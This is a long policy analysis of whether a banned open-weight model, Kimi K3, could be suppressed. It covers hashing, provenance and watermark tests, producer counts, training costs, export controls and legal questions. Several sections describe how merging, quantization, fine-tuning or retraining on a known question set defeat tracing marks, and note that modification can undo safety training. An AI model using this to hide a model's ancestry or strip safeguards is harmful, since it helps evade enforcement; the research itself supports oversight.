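The simplest tool is a hash, a short code calculated from every bit of a file. The common SHA-256 formula produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated one. K3 has 96 weight files, so a government could email every hub in the world a complete list of their hashes in 6,144 characters. False alarms are too unlikely to plan for.

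A hash finds only exact copies. Two people who copied the same CD with different MP3 settings got files that sounded alike but had different hashes. In 2001, under a court order, Napster tried blocking songs by file name, but users got around this by misspelling the names. Napster then turned to acoustic fingerprinting, in which software stores the pattern of the strongest frequencies at each moment of a recording. MP3 encoding mostly discards quiet sounds, so the pattern survives.

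YouTube's Content ID, which dates from 2007, uses fingerprints for both sound and pictures. Rights holders supply reference copies, and YouTube compares each new upload with them. The system makes more than a billion claims a year, and uploaders dispute fewer than 1 per cent. It can check only videos that pass through YouTube, so it has no effect on files friends send each other.

### Why ordinary use defeats a hash

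People usually change model files just to use them. Quantizing a model rewrites nearly every number in it. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging, so that 0.40 in one and 0.50 in another become 0.45. Converting a model to the format that home software reads changes the file's hash, though every weight stays the same. A hub could hash each block of weights separately, which would catch a repackaged copy but not a quantized or merged one.

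*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Developers like merging because it combines the skills of several models without further training.

### Small files that change large models

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, but it can change all of them, and it produces a new file as large as the original.

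An adapter stores only the changes to a model's weights. Much of a language model consists of square blocks of weights, and a typical block might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. The most common kind of adapter leaves that block unchanged and trains two thin ones, of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, where 16 is the adapter's "rank". The software multiplies the thin blocks together to get a full-sized block of changes, then adds it to the original weights. The two thin blocks hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 per cent as many as the original block.

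The 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers, each with four attention weight matrices. A rank-16 adapter for all 128 matrices takes up about 34 MB at 16 bits per number, roughly the size of eight MP3 songs, compared with about 14 GB for the model itself.

People can share a modification as a small file while the large base model stays lawful and easy to find. Fans who translate old Japanese console games similarly publish a patch that contains only their changes, which each player applies to a copy of the game.

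Vicuna's developers released their 2023 chatbot as a "delta" because it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's first LLaMA model, whose licence did not let them publish its weights. The delta was each Vicuna weight minus the matching LLaMA weight. If a weight was 0.512 in LLaMA and 0.518 in Vicuna, the delta file had 0.006. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add the two files together to get Vicuna. The delta had as many numbers as the whole model, so it did not shorten the download.

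How an adapter affects enforcement depends on whether the base model or the adapter is banned. If a government bans the base model, adapters for it are useless to anyone who can't get the base. If it bans only the adapter, the enforcer has to find a 34 MB file, which is much closer in size to DeCSS than to K3. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that enough further modification can undo any model's safety training, so a derivative may be more dangerous than the model that officials assessed.

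### How many derivatives there are

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported that Hugging Face had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, and already described the site as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and mapped their family trees. By August 2026 the count had reached 2.96 million, about ten times the 2023 figure.

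One family in the 2025 study began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, so most of the family descended from copies that IBM had not made. K3 is far too large for most hobbyists to fine-tune, so its family will probably contain a larger share of quantized copies than Granite's.

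Derivatives also account for many downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models trained further on general text, and 4 per cent to quantized ones. If a banned model followed that pattern, an order that removed only the original would leave about two fifths of the downloads unaffected.

Laufer and colleagues could draw the trees because uploaders label their models with the name of the parent. An enforcer can use the same labels, but uploaders don't have to add them. Other descriptions are unreliable too. About 30 per cent of derivatives had a description page that mentioned automatic generation. The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually to a looser one and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference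 for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

### Comparing the weights

A tester who has both files can compare the weights directly. One simple method is to treat each model's weights as one long list and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. The score is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and about 0 when they are unrelated. A fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to its parent's, whereas models trained separately from different random starting points have very different weights, even if they share the same design and training text.

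Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on seven model families in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a match. The method identified 91.7 per cent of the derivatives and raised no false alarms in 588 unrelated pairs. A second method, which compares quantities that stay the same when someone reorders a model's internal units, identified 93.9 per cent, also without false alarms.

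They also tested their own method, which runs both models on 200 short texts and records how strongly each layer changes the calculation. It caught every derivative and raised no false alarms in 672 unrelated pairs. The table gives scores for models made from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

| Derivative | Further training | Similarity of weights | Similarity of layer-by-layer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
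| Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Sheared Llama, cut to 1.3 billion weights | none | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Direct comparison works well until the new training approaches the scale of the original, but it fails when someone deletes part of the model. It also fails when someone reorders the internal units, even though this doesn't change the model's answers. The layer-by-layer method still worked in all these cases. Tang and colleagues then tested it against an opponent who knew exactly how it worked but not which 200 texts it used. Training the model to evade detection did not get it below the detection threshold, and more aggressive attempts mainly damaged the model.

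Their method requires running the suspect model, which is expensive for a model the size of K3. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) avoid that expense by comparing one pair of weight blocks at a time, starting with the table that represents each token as a list of numbers. In Kimi K2, that table is about 2.3 GB of a 959 GB download. They calculate how likely the resemblance would be by chance, and say the test still works after trillions of tokens of extra training.

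Their test set was LeaFBench, which has 149 models according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). At a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, their method caught all the derivatives, and four others caught 37, 63, 94 and 99 per cent. REEF, which caught 63 per cent, compares the models' internal signals. Tang and colleagues also tested REEF at its recommended threshold, and it classified every unrelated pair as related. Models that learn from similar text develop similar internal signals, so this similarity is weak evidence of copying.

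Weight comparisons would trace DeepSeek's Qwen-based students of R1 to Qwen and miss R1 altogether.

### Comparing the answers

A company that sells access to a model doesn't have to disclose the weights. Outsiders can only query the model and examine its outputs, which tend to resemble those of the original if the model is a derivative.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models, then compares the next token each one produces. If the suspect matched the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 410, the gap of 21 percentage points would be nearly ten times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

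In tests on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, the method found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives using 3,000 prompts, and 90 to 95 per cent of its accusations were correct. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the method began to detect slight resemblances between independent models. Two medical models, for example, may answer alike because they were trained on similar texts. The choice of unrelated models also mattered. With only four of them, chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the accusations were correct.

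*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) recognises modified copies by looking for mistakes they share with the parent model. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 to which the parent reliably gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

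Across 770 pairs of models, their test caught 87.8 per cent of derivatives at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Four earlier methods, including the one from Nikolić and colleagues, caught between 7 and 19 per cent. That is far below what Nikolić and colleagues had reported, largely because many of the suspect models received the questions through a chat format that their parents had not used. When every model received plain text, the best earlier method caught 81.6 per cent and the new test caught 89.8 per cent. An enforcer testing a commercial service can't choose the format, so the lower figures are probably more realistic for the older methods.

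A service could also tamper with its answers. The 40 questions come from a public exam, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew this could retrain a model to answer that exam differently. They advise against enforcement based on their score alone.

### Marks planted by the developer

A developer can make a model easier to trace by planting a mark before release, such as a secret set of answers. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) use 192 ordinary questions that each have two acceptable answers. They edit the model so that its choices form a hidden code, which is redundant enough to recover even if a third of the 24 groups of answers are wrong.

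One design's mark was recovered every time from three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, after fine-tuning, merging with other models, pruning (deleting weights) and quantization to 4 bits. Five earlier designs did much worse, especially after merging. In Qwen3-8B, none of the five scored above 5 per cent after any of four merges, although one survived merging almost intact in a Llama model. *FPEdit* (2025), another design of this kind, had no false alarms, but its mark also survived less often as the share of the other model in a merge increased.

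The other common kind of mark is in the text the model writes. At each step, a secret key determines which quarter of all possible tokens is favoured, and the developer trains the model to choose favoured tokens a little more often. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 favoured ones, give or take 6. If a passage contains 90, the model that wrote it almost certainly had the mark. An investigator can run this check on published text without contacting the service that produced it.

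These marks become harder to detect when people modify the model. The figures below show the share of marked texts that a detector caught while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unmarked ones.

| Source | Before changes | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scharff and colleagues, standard method | about 98% | 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, 28–40% on others |
| *MarkTune* | 96% | 75% after quantization to 8 bits, 84% after pruning, 58% after merging |
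| *OpenMarkX* | not comparable | 28% after an equal merge with the unmarked original, 17% after long fine-tuning on mathematics |

*MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenMarkX* (2025) each describe an improved mark, so ordinary marks probably do worse. Scharff and colleagues simulated merging during training, which raised detection after one kind of merge by an average of 25 percentage points. Casper and colleagues list quantization among the changes that can hide a mark, but the evaluation they cite, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), found no visible difference between 8 and 4 bits and concluded that quantization was not a challenge for the marks it tested.

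A government can't add a mark to weights that people have already downloaded, and a developer in a rival country has little reason to help foreign enforcers find its model. Few developers seem to mark their models for their own purposes either. Casper and colleagues found no mention of a tracing method in the documentation of 16 prominent open models, including the most downloaded of 2025.

### Scanning a whole hub

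A hub could combine these tests into something like YouTube's Content ID. The fingerprints would take little space, since Tang and colleagues' method needs about 0.14 MB for a model as large as Kimi K2. Casper and colleagues consider it impractical with current methods to build a full family tree of the models on a site like Hugging Face, because it would take millions of pairwise comparisons and thousands of new models might arrive each day. Checking for one banned model is easier, because the hub needs only one comparison per upload and can skip obviously different kinds of model, such as speech recognisers.

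False alarms would be harder to manage. Suppose a hub has 2.96 million models, of which 1,000 are undeclared derivatives of a banned one. A test that catches 87.8 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models would flag 878 derivatives and about 29,600 other models. Only about 3 per cent of the flagged models would be derivatives.

Weight comparisons do better, but nobody has tested them on enough models to know how much better. They raised no false alarms in 672 pairs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.45 per cent, which would mean some 13,000 wrong accusations across the site. Running the second test only on models that the first flags would cut that to around 130 if the errors were independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, because every method has more trouble telling apart models with similar designs and training data. Even if the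 number rose to a few hundred, a person could review the cases by hand.

The scan would cover only what people upload to that hub, so it would miss modified copies that volunteers share by torrent or on portable drives.

### How much change makes a new model

Even a perfect test would show only that one model descends from another, so lawmakers would still have to decide how distant a descendant the ban covers.

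Music law has a rough test for modified copies. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2019 that using even a very short sample of a recording needs the producer's permission, unless the sample is unrecognisable to the ear in the new track. Model weights have no comparable test, because a user may notice no resemblance between two models even when comparing their weights shows beyond doubt that they are related.

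The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act suggest a numerical threshold for assigning legal duties, though not for recognising copies. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By that measure, Vicuna 1.5 is far from being a new model, since its 370 million training tokens are less than 0.02 per cent of the 2 trillion that Meta used for Llama 2.

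The table's longest-trained models show how such a rule can go wrong. Code Llama's extra 500 billion tokens are a quarter of Llama 2's training, which is below the line. Llemma started from Code Llama and added another 200 billion tokens, 8 per cent of the training up to that point, which is also below the line. Together the two steps add 35 per cent to Llama 2's training, which is above the line. Whether Llemma counts as a new model therefore depends on whether the regulator measures from Code Llama or Llama 2.

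Merged models are even harder to recognise. A model can take any share of its weights from a banned model and the rest from a lawful one, and Casper and colleagues say that current methods can't reliably measure how much each parent contributed. A ban on models with any weights from a banned model may reach owners who didn't know their model's ancestry, but if the ban applies only when most of the weights come from a banned model, people can evade it by merging in more lawful weights.

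A government could ignore ancestry and test what each model can do. That suits a ban on a dangerous ability, because a derivative may have lost the ability and an unrelated model may have it. Testing doesn't suit a ban based on a model's origin, because officials who fear hidden flaws in code written by Chinese models would want to know about every descendant, however well it scored on their tests.

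Licences already make distinctions of this sort, with limited success. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military work despite the licence prohibiting it.

There is little public evidence on whether hubs remove derivatives along with the original. The derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, stayed on Hugging Face after its developer deleted the original in 2024, but the developer acted by choice, and no court or regulator had asked for the derivatives to be removed. Casper and colleagues note that hubs can struggle to find and remove models that break their existing rules. Stokel-Walker's count of models labelled as lacking safeguards suggests that a hub may leave such files up even when uploaders disclose the change.

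Hugging Face lists a model's declared derivatives on the model's page, so an order that also named them could get them removed within days. Removing the original would also break most of its adapters for casual users, because the software usually downloads the base model by name. Anyone with another copy of the base model can point the software to it. Quantized and merged versions would keep working because they are complete models.

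## Counting who could supply a replacement

Removing one AI model achieves little while others of similar ability are available. If an enforcer removed every copy of Kimi K3, including the renamed and modified ones, most of its users would switch to another company's model, and some would hardly notice. Someone who wants a program repaired will use any model that can repair it. Films are harder to replace, because a person who wants to watch *Titanic* won't settle for a different film. A studio that got the pirated copies taken down had therefore protected *Titanic*.

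New models are much scarcer than new films, though. Studios worldwide released thousands of films a year, and anyone with a disc drive could rip one. A leading model needs a large training run, which few organisations can afford. An enforcer who can't remove every copy may still be able to act against the producers.

### Who makes the leading open models

With rare exceptions, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk. The exceptions it names are Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron. The lead changed hands quickly. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) recalls that the open models people talked about were once almost always Meta's Llamas.

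| Organisation | Country | Open release, 2025–26 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion |
| Ant Group | China | Ling-1T | 1 trillion |
| Z.ai | China | GLM 5 series | about 750 billion |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | R1 | 671 billion |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion |
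| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 | 31 billion |

MiniMax, Meituan and Xiaomi in China, IBM and the nonprofit Ai2 in the United States, and LG in South Korea have also released their own models. A generous count comes to perhaps twenty organisations, fewer than ten of which have released anything close to K3's class. By comparison, Lambert counts four substantial providers of closed models.

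Downloads are less concentrated than production. For August 2024 to August 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted downloads of models less than a year old. Individuals and online communities had well over half, Chinese organisations 17.1 per cent and American ones 15.8 per cent. The largest single share, 16.4 per cent, went to a community that repackages other developers' models for home use. DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen team 4.6 per cent, and no other company that trains language models was in the top ten. The paper credits each download to whoever uploaded the file, so these shares understate how much people depend on the few organisations that trained the original models.

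RedMonk cites a report that Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed through OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent by the summer of 2026. This figure probably overstates their share of the whole market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a measure because its users are atypical and its figures favour models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

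### What a training run costs

Some developers have published how many accelerator-hours they used to train an open model. The costs in the table are based on $2 per accelerator-hour, the rate DeepSeek used in its own estimate.

| Model | Accelerator-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
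| DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 7.4 million | $14.8 million |

These figures allow a rough estimate for K3. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to both the number of weights the model uses per token and the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, 2.8 times as many. If Moonshot also trained it on twice as many tokens, which is a guess, K3 took 5.6 times the computing, or about 16 million accelerator-hours. That would cost $32 million at DeepSeek's rate and about $69 million at Featherless's rental price of $4.29 an hour.

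So K3 may have cost about as much to train as a medium-budget Hollywood film. Sixteen million accelerator-hours means about 7,400 accelerators running nonstop for three months. That is far too many to rent unnoticed, and more than 400 times the 16 that can run the finished model.

The final training run is only part of the cost of building a model. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. A newcomer with $69 million but no experienced staff, prepared data or tested software probably couldn't build a model like K3. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, on why so few companies give their models away: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

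### What the weights leave out

Someone who holds K3's weights can't make K4 from them. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains why he had objected to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. He assumed in 2016 that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory. Instead, he writes, people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it".

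Fine-tuning can improve a model at a particular job, and developers can use a large model to train a small one. But both methods start from a model that another organisation trained, and neither has yet let an outsider turn an open model into a clearly stronger general one without a great deal of computing.

In the Wisconsin Law Review article *Unbundling AI Openness*, Parth Nobel, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma object to sorting AI systems into open and closed. They argue that a developer can release or withhold each part of a system separately, including the computing, the data, the source code and the weights. Users increasingly get the weights without the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

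In June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model that, Lawfare reports, it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists six national or regional projects that started wholly or partly from Mistral's models, including Poland's PLLuM, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Denmark's Danish Foundation Models. Nobody can switch off the models these governments already have, but when those models become outdated, the governments will need a new base model from one of the same few producers.

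Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this with the telephone networks that the Chinese company Huawei built in poorer countries. In her view, the supplier's power lies in the next release, which the customer doesn't have yet. She also thinks the dependence is still shallow, because a ministry can retrain on an American model next quarter. Shallow dependence makes enforcement harder, since users who can easily switch suppliers will do so when one withdraws.

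### Producers who change their minds

A producer can stop publishing weights, publish them on stricter terms, or remove dangerous material from a model before releasing it, and all three happened in 2026.

Moonshot published K3's weights under a stricter licence than K2's, requiring large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. Sharma links this requirement to Moonshot's wish to sell access itself, and reports that its revenue from doing so had tripled since the release. Meta kept Muse Spark, its successor to Llama, closed, calling it "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it announced a smaller model distilled from Spark, with weights to follow, then announced a newer version before the first one's weights had come out. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3.8, a line it had previously kept closed. The 27-billion-weight model has a standard open-source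 licence, while the 2.4-trillion-weight model's licence restricts commercial use.

RedMonk also tracks the delay between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. Chinese companies typically take 10 to 14 days, while American companies often take a hundred or more, if they release the weights at all. K3 took 11 days. Until the weights are released, one company can still decide what happens to every copy.

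None of these changes affects files that people already have, so K2 and the Llama models still circulate on their old terms. A producer's withdrawal does not leave users without a model either. When Meta stopped leading the open field, Chinese companies took its place within about a year. A licence clause about hosting businesses restrains only companies that Moonshot could find and sue.

Removing dangerous material from training works better, but so far it has only reduced the danger. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which undid about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor's score of 33. A model's hacking ability probably depends largely on the same general programming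 skill that customers pay for, and no filter can remove that skill without making the product worse. Someone could also fine-tune the model on the missing material, although that is expensive with 2.8 trillion weights.

### What the American government has done

American officials spent much of 2026 discussing direct penalties for Chinese AI companies. In June, Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other firms to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, days after Moonshot announced K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives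 Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, took this as a sign that the administration had settled its internal argument and was certain to list some companies.

Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The measure that took effect in November concerned chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that limits sales of AI chips to overseas data centres. It covers countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. The stated aim is to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, which they could previously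 do by renting machines abroad.

The rule took effect on 19 November. A week later The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported what people familiar with two of the companies expected from it:

- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expected that to become a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing.
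- Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed it, and the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These are anonymous forecasts, and Chinese companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to describe it as painful. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. If that claim holds up in use, the chip rule has slowed Chinese developers and made them more efficient, but has not stopped them.

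Both of the year's American export controls acted at a chokepoint, as Khawam thinks such controls must. The chokepoint in June was Anthropic, because every user of its two closed models had to go through the company. That control's legal basis is uncertain, since according to Harvard Law Review it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The chokepoint in November was the supply of accelerators for training. That control relies on ordinary restrictions on physical goods, although smugglers can evade those too.

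Putting a developer on the Entity List might do less than supporters hope. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu (now Z.ai) in January 2025. The company has since released several leading open models, and Hugging Face, an American company, used one of them to investigate its break-in. The list restricts what Americans may sell to Zhipu but does not cover files that Zhipu gives away.

### What the Chinese government has done

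Most of the leading producers are under Chinese rather than American jurisdiction. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider K3 or its contemporaries an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds. He finds it unlikely that they will act because models help dissidents organise, as is commonly guessed, since China already identifies and monitors people online whatever software they use.

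In July, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as severe as barring public release (CNAS, 2026). On 16 October, the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also ban the export of tools that generate malicious code and restrict the export of tools that find software flaws (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

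AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's proposed AI export controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that open-source exports would have a simplified licence. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would be exempt. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to its models but would need permission to give them certain weights.

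Public consultation on the draft rules closed on 15 November. Until the final rules come out, exporters have to register certain transfers. Z.ai and Moonshot published new weights during the consultation, so the draft did not deter them. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as Beijing showing that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

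By exempting published technology, the government in effect admits that it can't call it back. American policy doesn't try to recall released models either, since the chip rule affects models that nobody has trained yet. If both governments decided to stop the release of models above some level of ability, they would cover nearly every organisation in the table. The main exception would be Mistral, which Consensus Drift calls the nearest thing to a leading open-weight laboratory outside the two countries. Film studios never had so few suppliers to deal with. But both governments would have to want this at the same time, and each suspects that its own restraint would benefit the other.

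### Small models have many more possible makers

The argument that few organizations could supply a replacement weakens quickly as models get smaller. By the method used for K3, a model with 27 billion weights, all of them used for every token, would need about 2 million accelerator-hours to train on 15 trillion tokens. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, which is consistent with the published figures for Olmo 3. A university consortium, a medium-sized company or almost any national government could afford it. Someone who starts from an existing model can spend far less.

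The machines are also easier to find. Two million hours is about 930 accelerators running for three months, which data centres in dozens of countries can supply. The American rule would make it harder for a Chinese company to rent them but would not affect a Korean one.

According to RedMonk, American producers mostly release smaller models, while Chinese producers favour models with 70 billion weights or more. A campaign against Chinese producers would therefore remove most of the largest open models but leave plenty that run on one gaming card. If models of about 30 billion weights already have the ability that worries an assessor, counting producers will not help much, and the assessor should treat the supply of replacements as more or less unlimited.

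### Who would pay for enforcement

Record companies and film studios wanted copyright enforcement and paid for it, while the state mostly provided the courts. Between 2003 and 2008, the American record industry sued about 35,000 people for sharing songs. Rights holders also hired firms to watch BitTorrent, and they give YouTube the reference copies that Content ID compares with uploads.

An open-weight developer gives its weights away on purpose and gains from every copy. Uren quotes Zixuan Li, a director of product at Z.ai, who said the company had to be open "for people to use our models". Sharma describes Qwen as a funnel into Alibaba's cloud business. Webster says the chip shortage adds another reason, because a company without enough accelerators to serve its customers can let other firms run its model and still win attention, investors and staff. If he is right, tighter chip controls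 may delay new Chinese models while making their developers more eager to publish them.

That leaves few people to do the work that record companies did. Alexander notes that nobody has admitted to leading the campaign against open weights, and that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. Uren repeats a claim, from a source Axios described as close to the administration, that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. If so, they don't all do it in public, since OpenAI and Google both signed NVIDIA's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". A closed developer whose weights leaked would behave more like a film studio, but no company has that reason to suppress K3.

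Under American law, a copyright holder can send a website a notice and expect it to remove the file quickly. The sender has to state, under penalty of perjury, that it acts for the owner. Anthropic and the Treasury can't send such a notice about K3, but Moonshot could if it has a copyright at all.

RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. American copyright requires a human author and some creativity, and the Supreme Court ruled in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that hard work alone isn't enough. An algorithm sets each weight's value, so the weights may not qualify even if training them cost millions of dollars. But people choose the data and the design, and a developer can argue that the weights are a product of those choices, much as a compiled program is a product of the code its author wrote. If courts reject that argument, K3's licence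 is a contract at most, and a hosting company that got the files from a third party without agreeing to any terms could ignore the clause about large businesses.

If the US government wanted to act against model weights without a complaint from their owner, it would also face the question of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls this unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are. The DeCSS litigation suggests that the government could still restrict weights if they are speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted DeCSS, because the order was aimed at what the code did. That order, however, enforced a statute Congress had written to protect copyright owners, and no such statute exists for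 weights.

Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may be unlawful. She observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing. For example, the defence act of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

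## Estimating how long the model stays worth suppressing

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, many people running K3 had a reason to switch, and they could run the new model on the same machines. An enforcer still hunting for copies of K3 would have been trying to suppress a model that its users were starting to abandon. Suppression takes effort every month it continues, so an assessor needs a rough estimate of how many months a model is worth suppressing.

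A model's competitive value depends on the alternatives, so it falls whenever somebody releases a better model. Its absolute ability, meaning the set of tasks it can do, stays the same. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus today will still be able to explain it in 2031.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure competitive value as a capability lag, the time between the best closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, about five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. Epoch estimates that the leading open models since January 2026 have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, compared with its October 2025 estimate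 of three months and 7 points.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates how far open models lagged closed ones on 3 December. He used an Artificial Analysis index to find when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days in between. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

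The lag grows by a day every day until another strong open model comes out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle". Suppose a strong open model appears every four months and is always two months behind on its first day. The lag then ranges from two to six months and averages four, but someone who measures only on release days will report two months.

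### Why the estimates disagree

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what is tested. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* Hacking tests showed a longer lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models four months older on short exercises, and to one nearly seven months older on simulated attacks against a company network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. In 2025, it measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

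Other estimates of the lag in hacking fall in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* cites a Lyptus Research estimate of 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3, the stronger model that followed GLM-5.2 in August. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions a gap of about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

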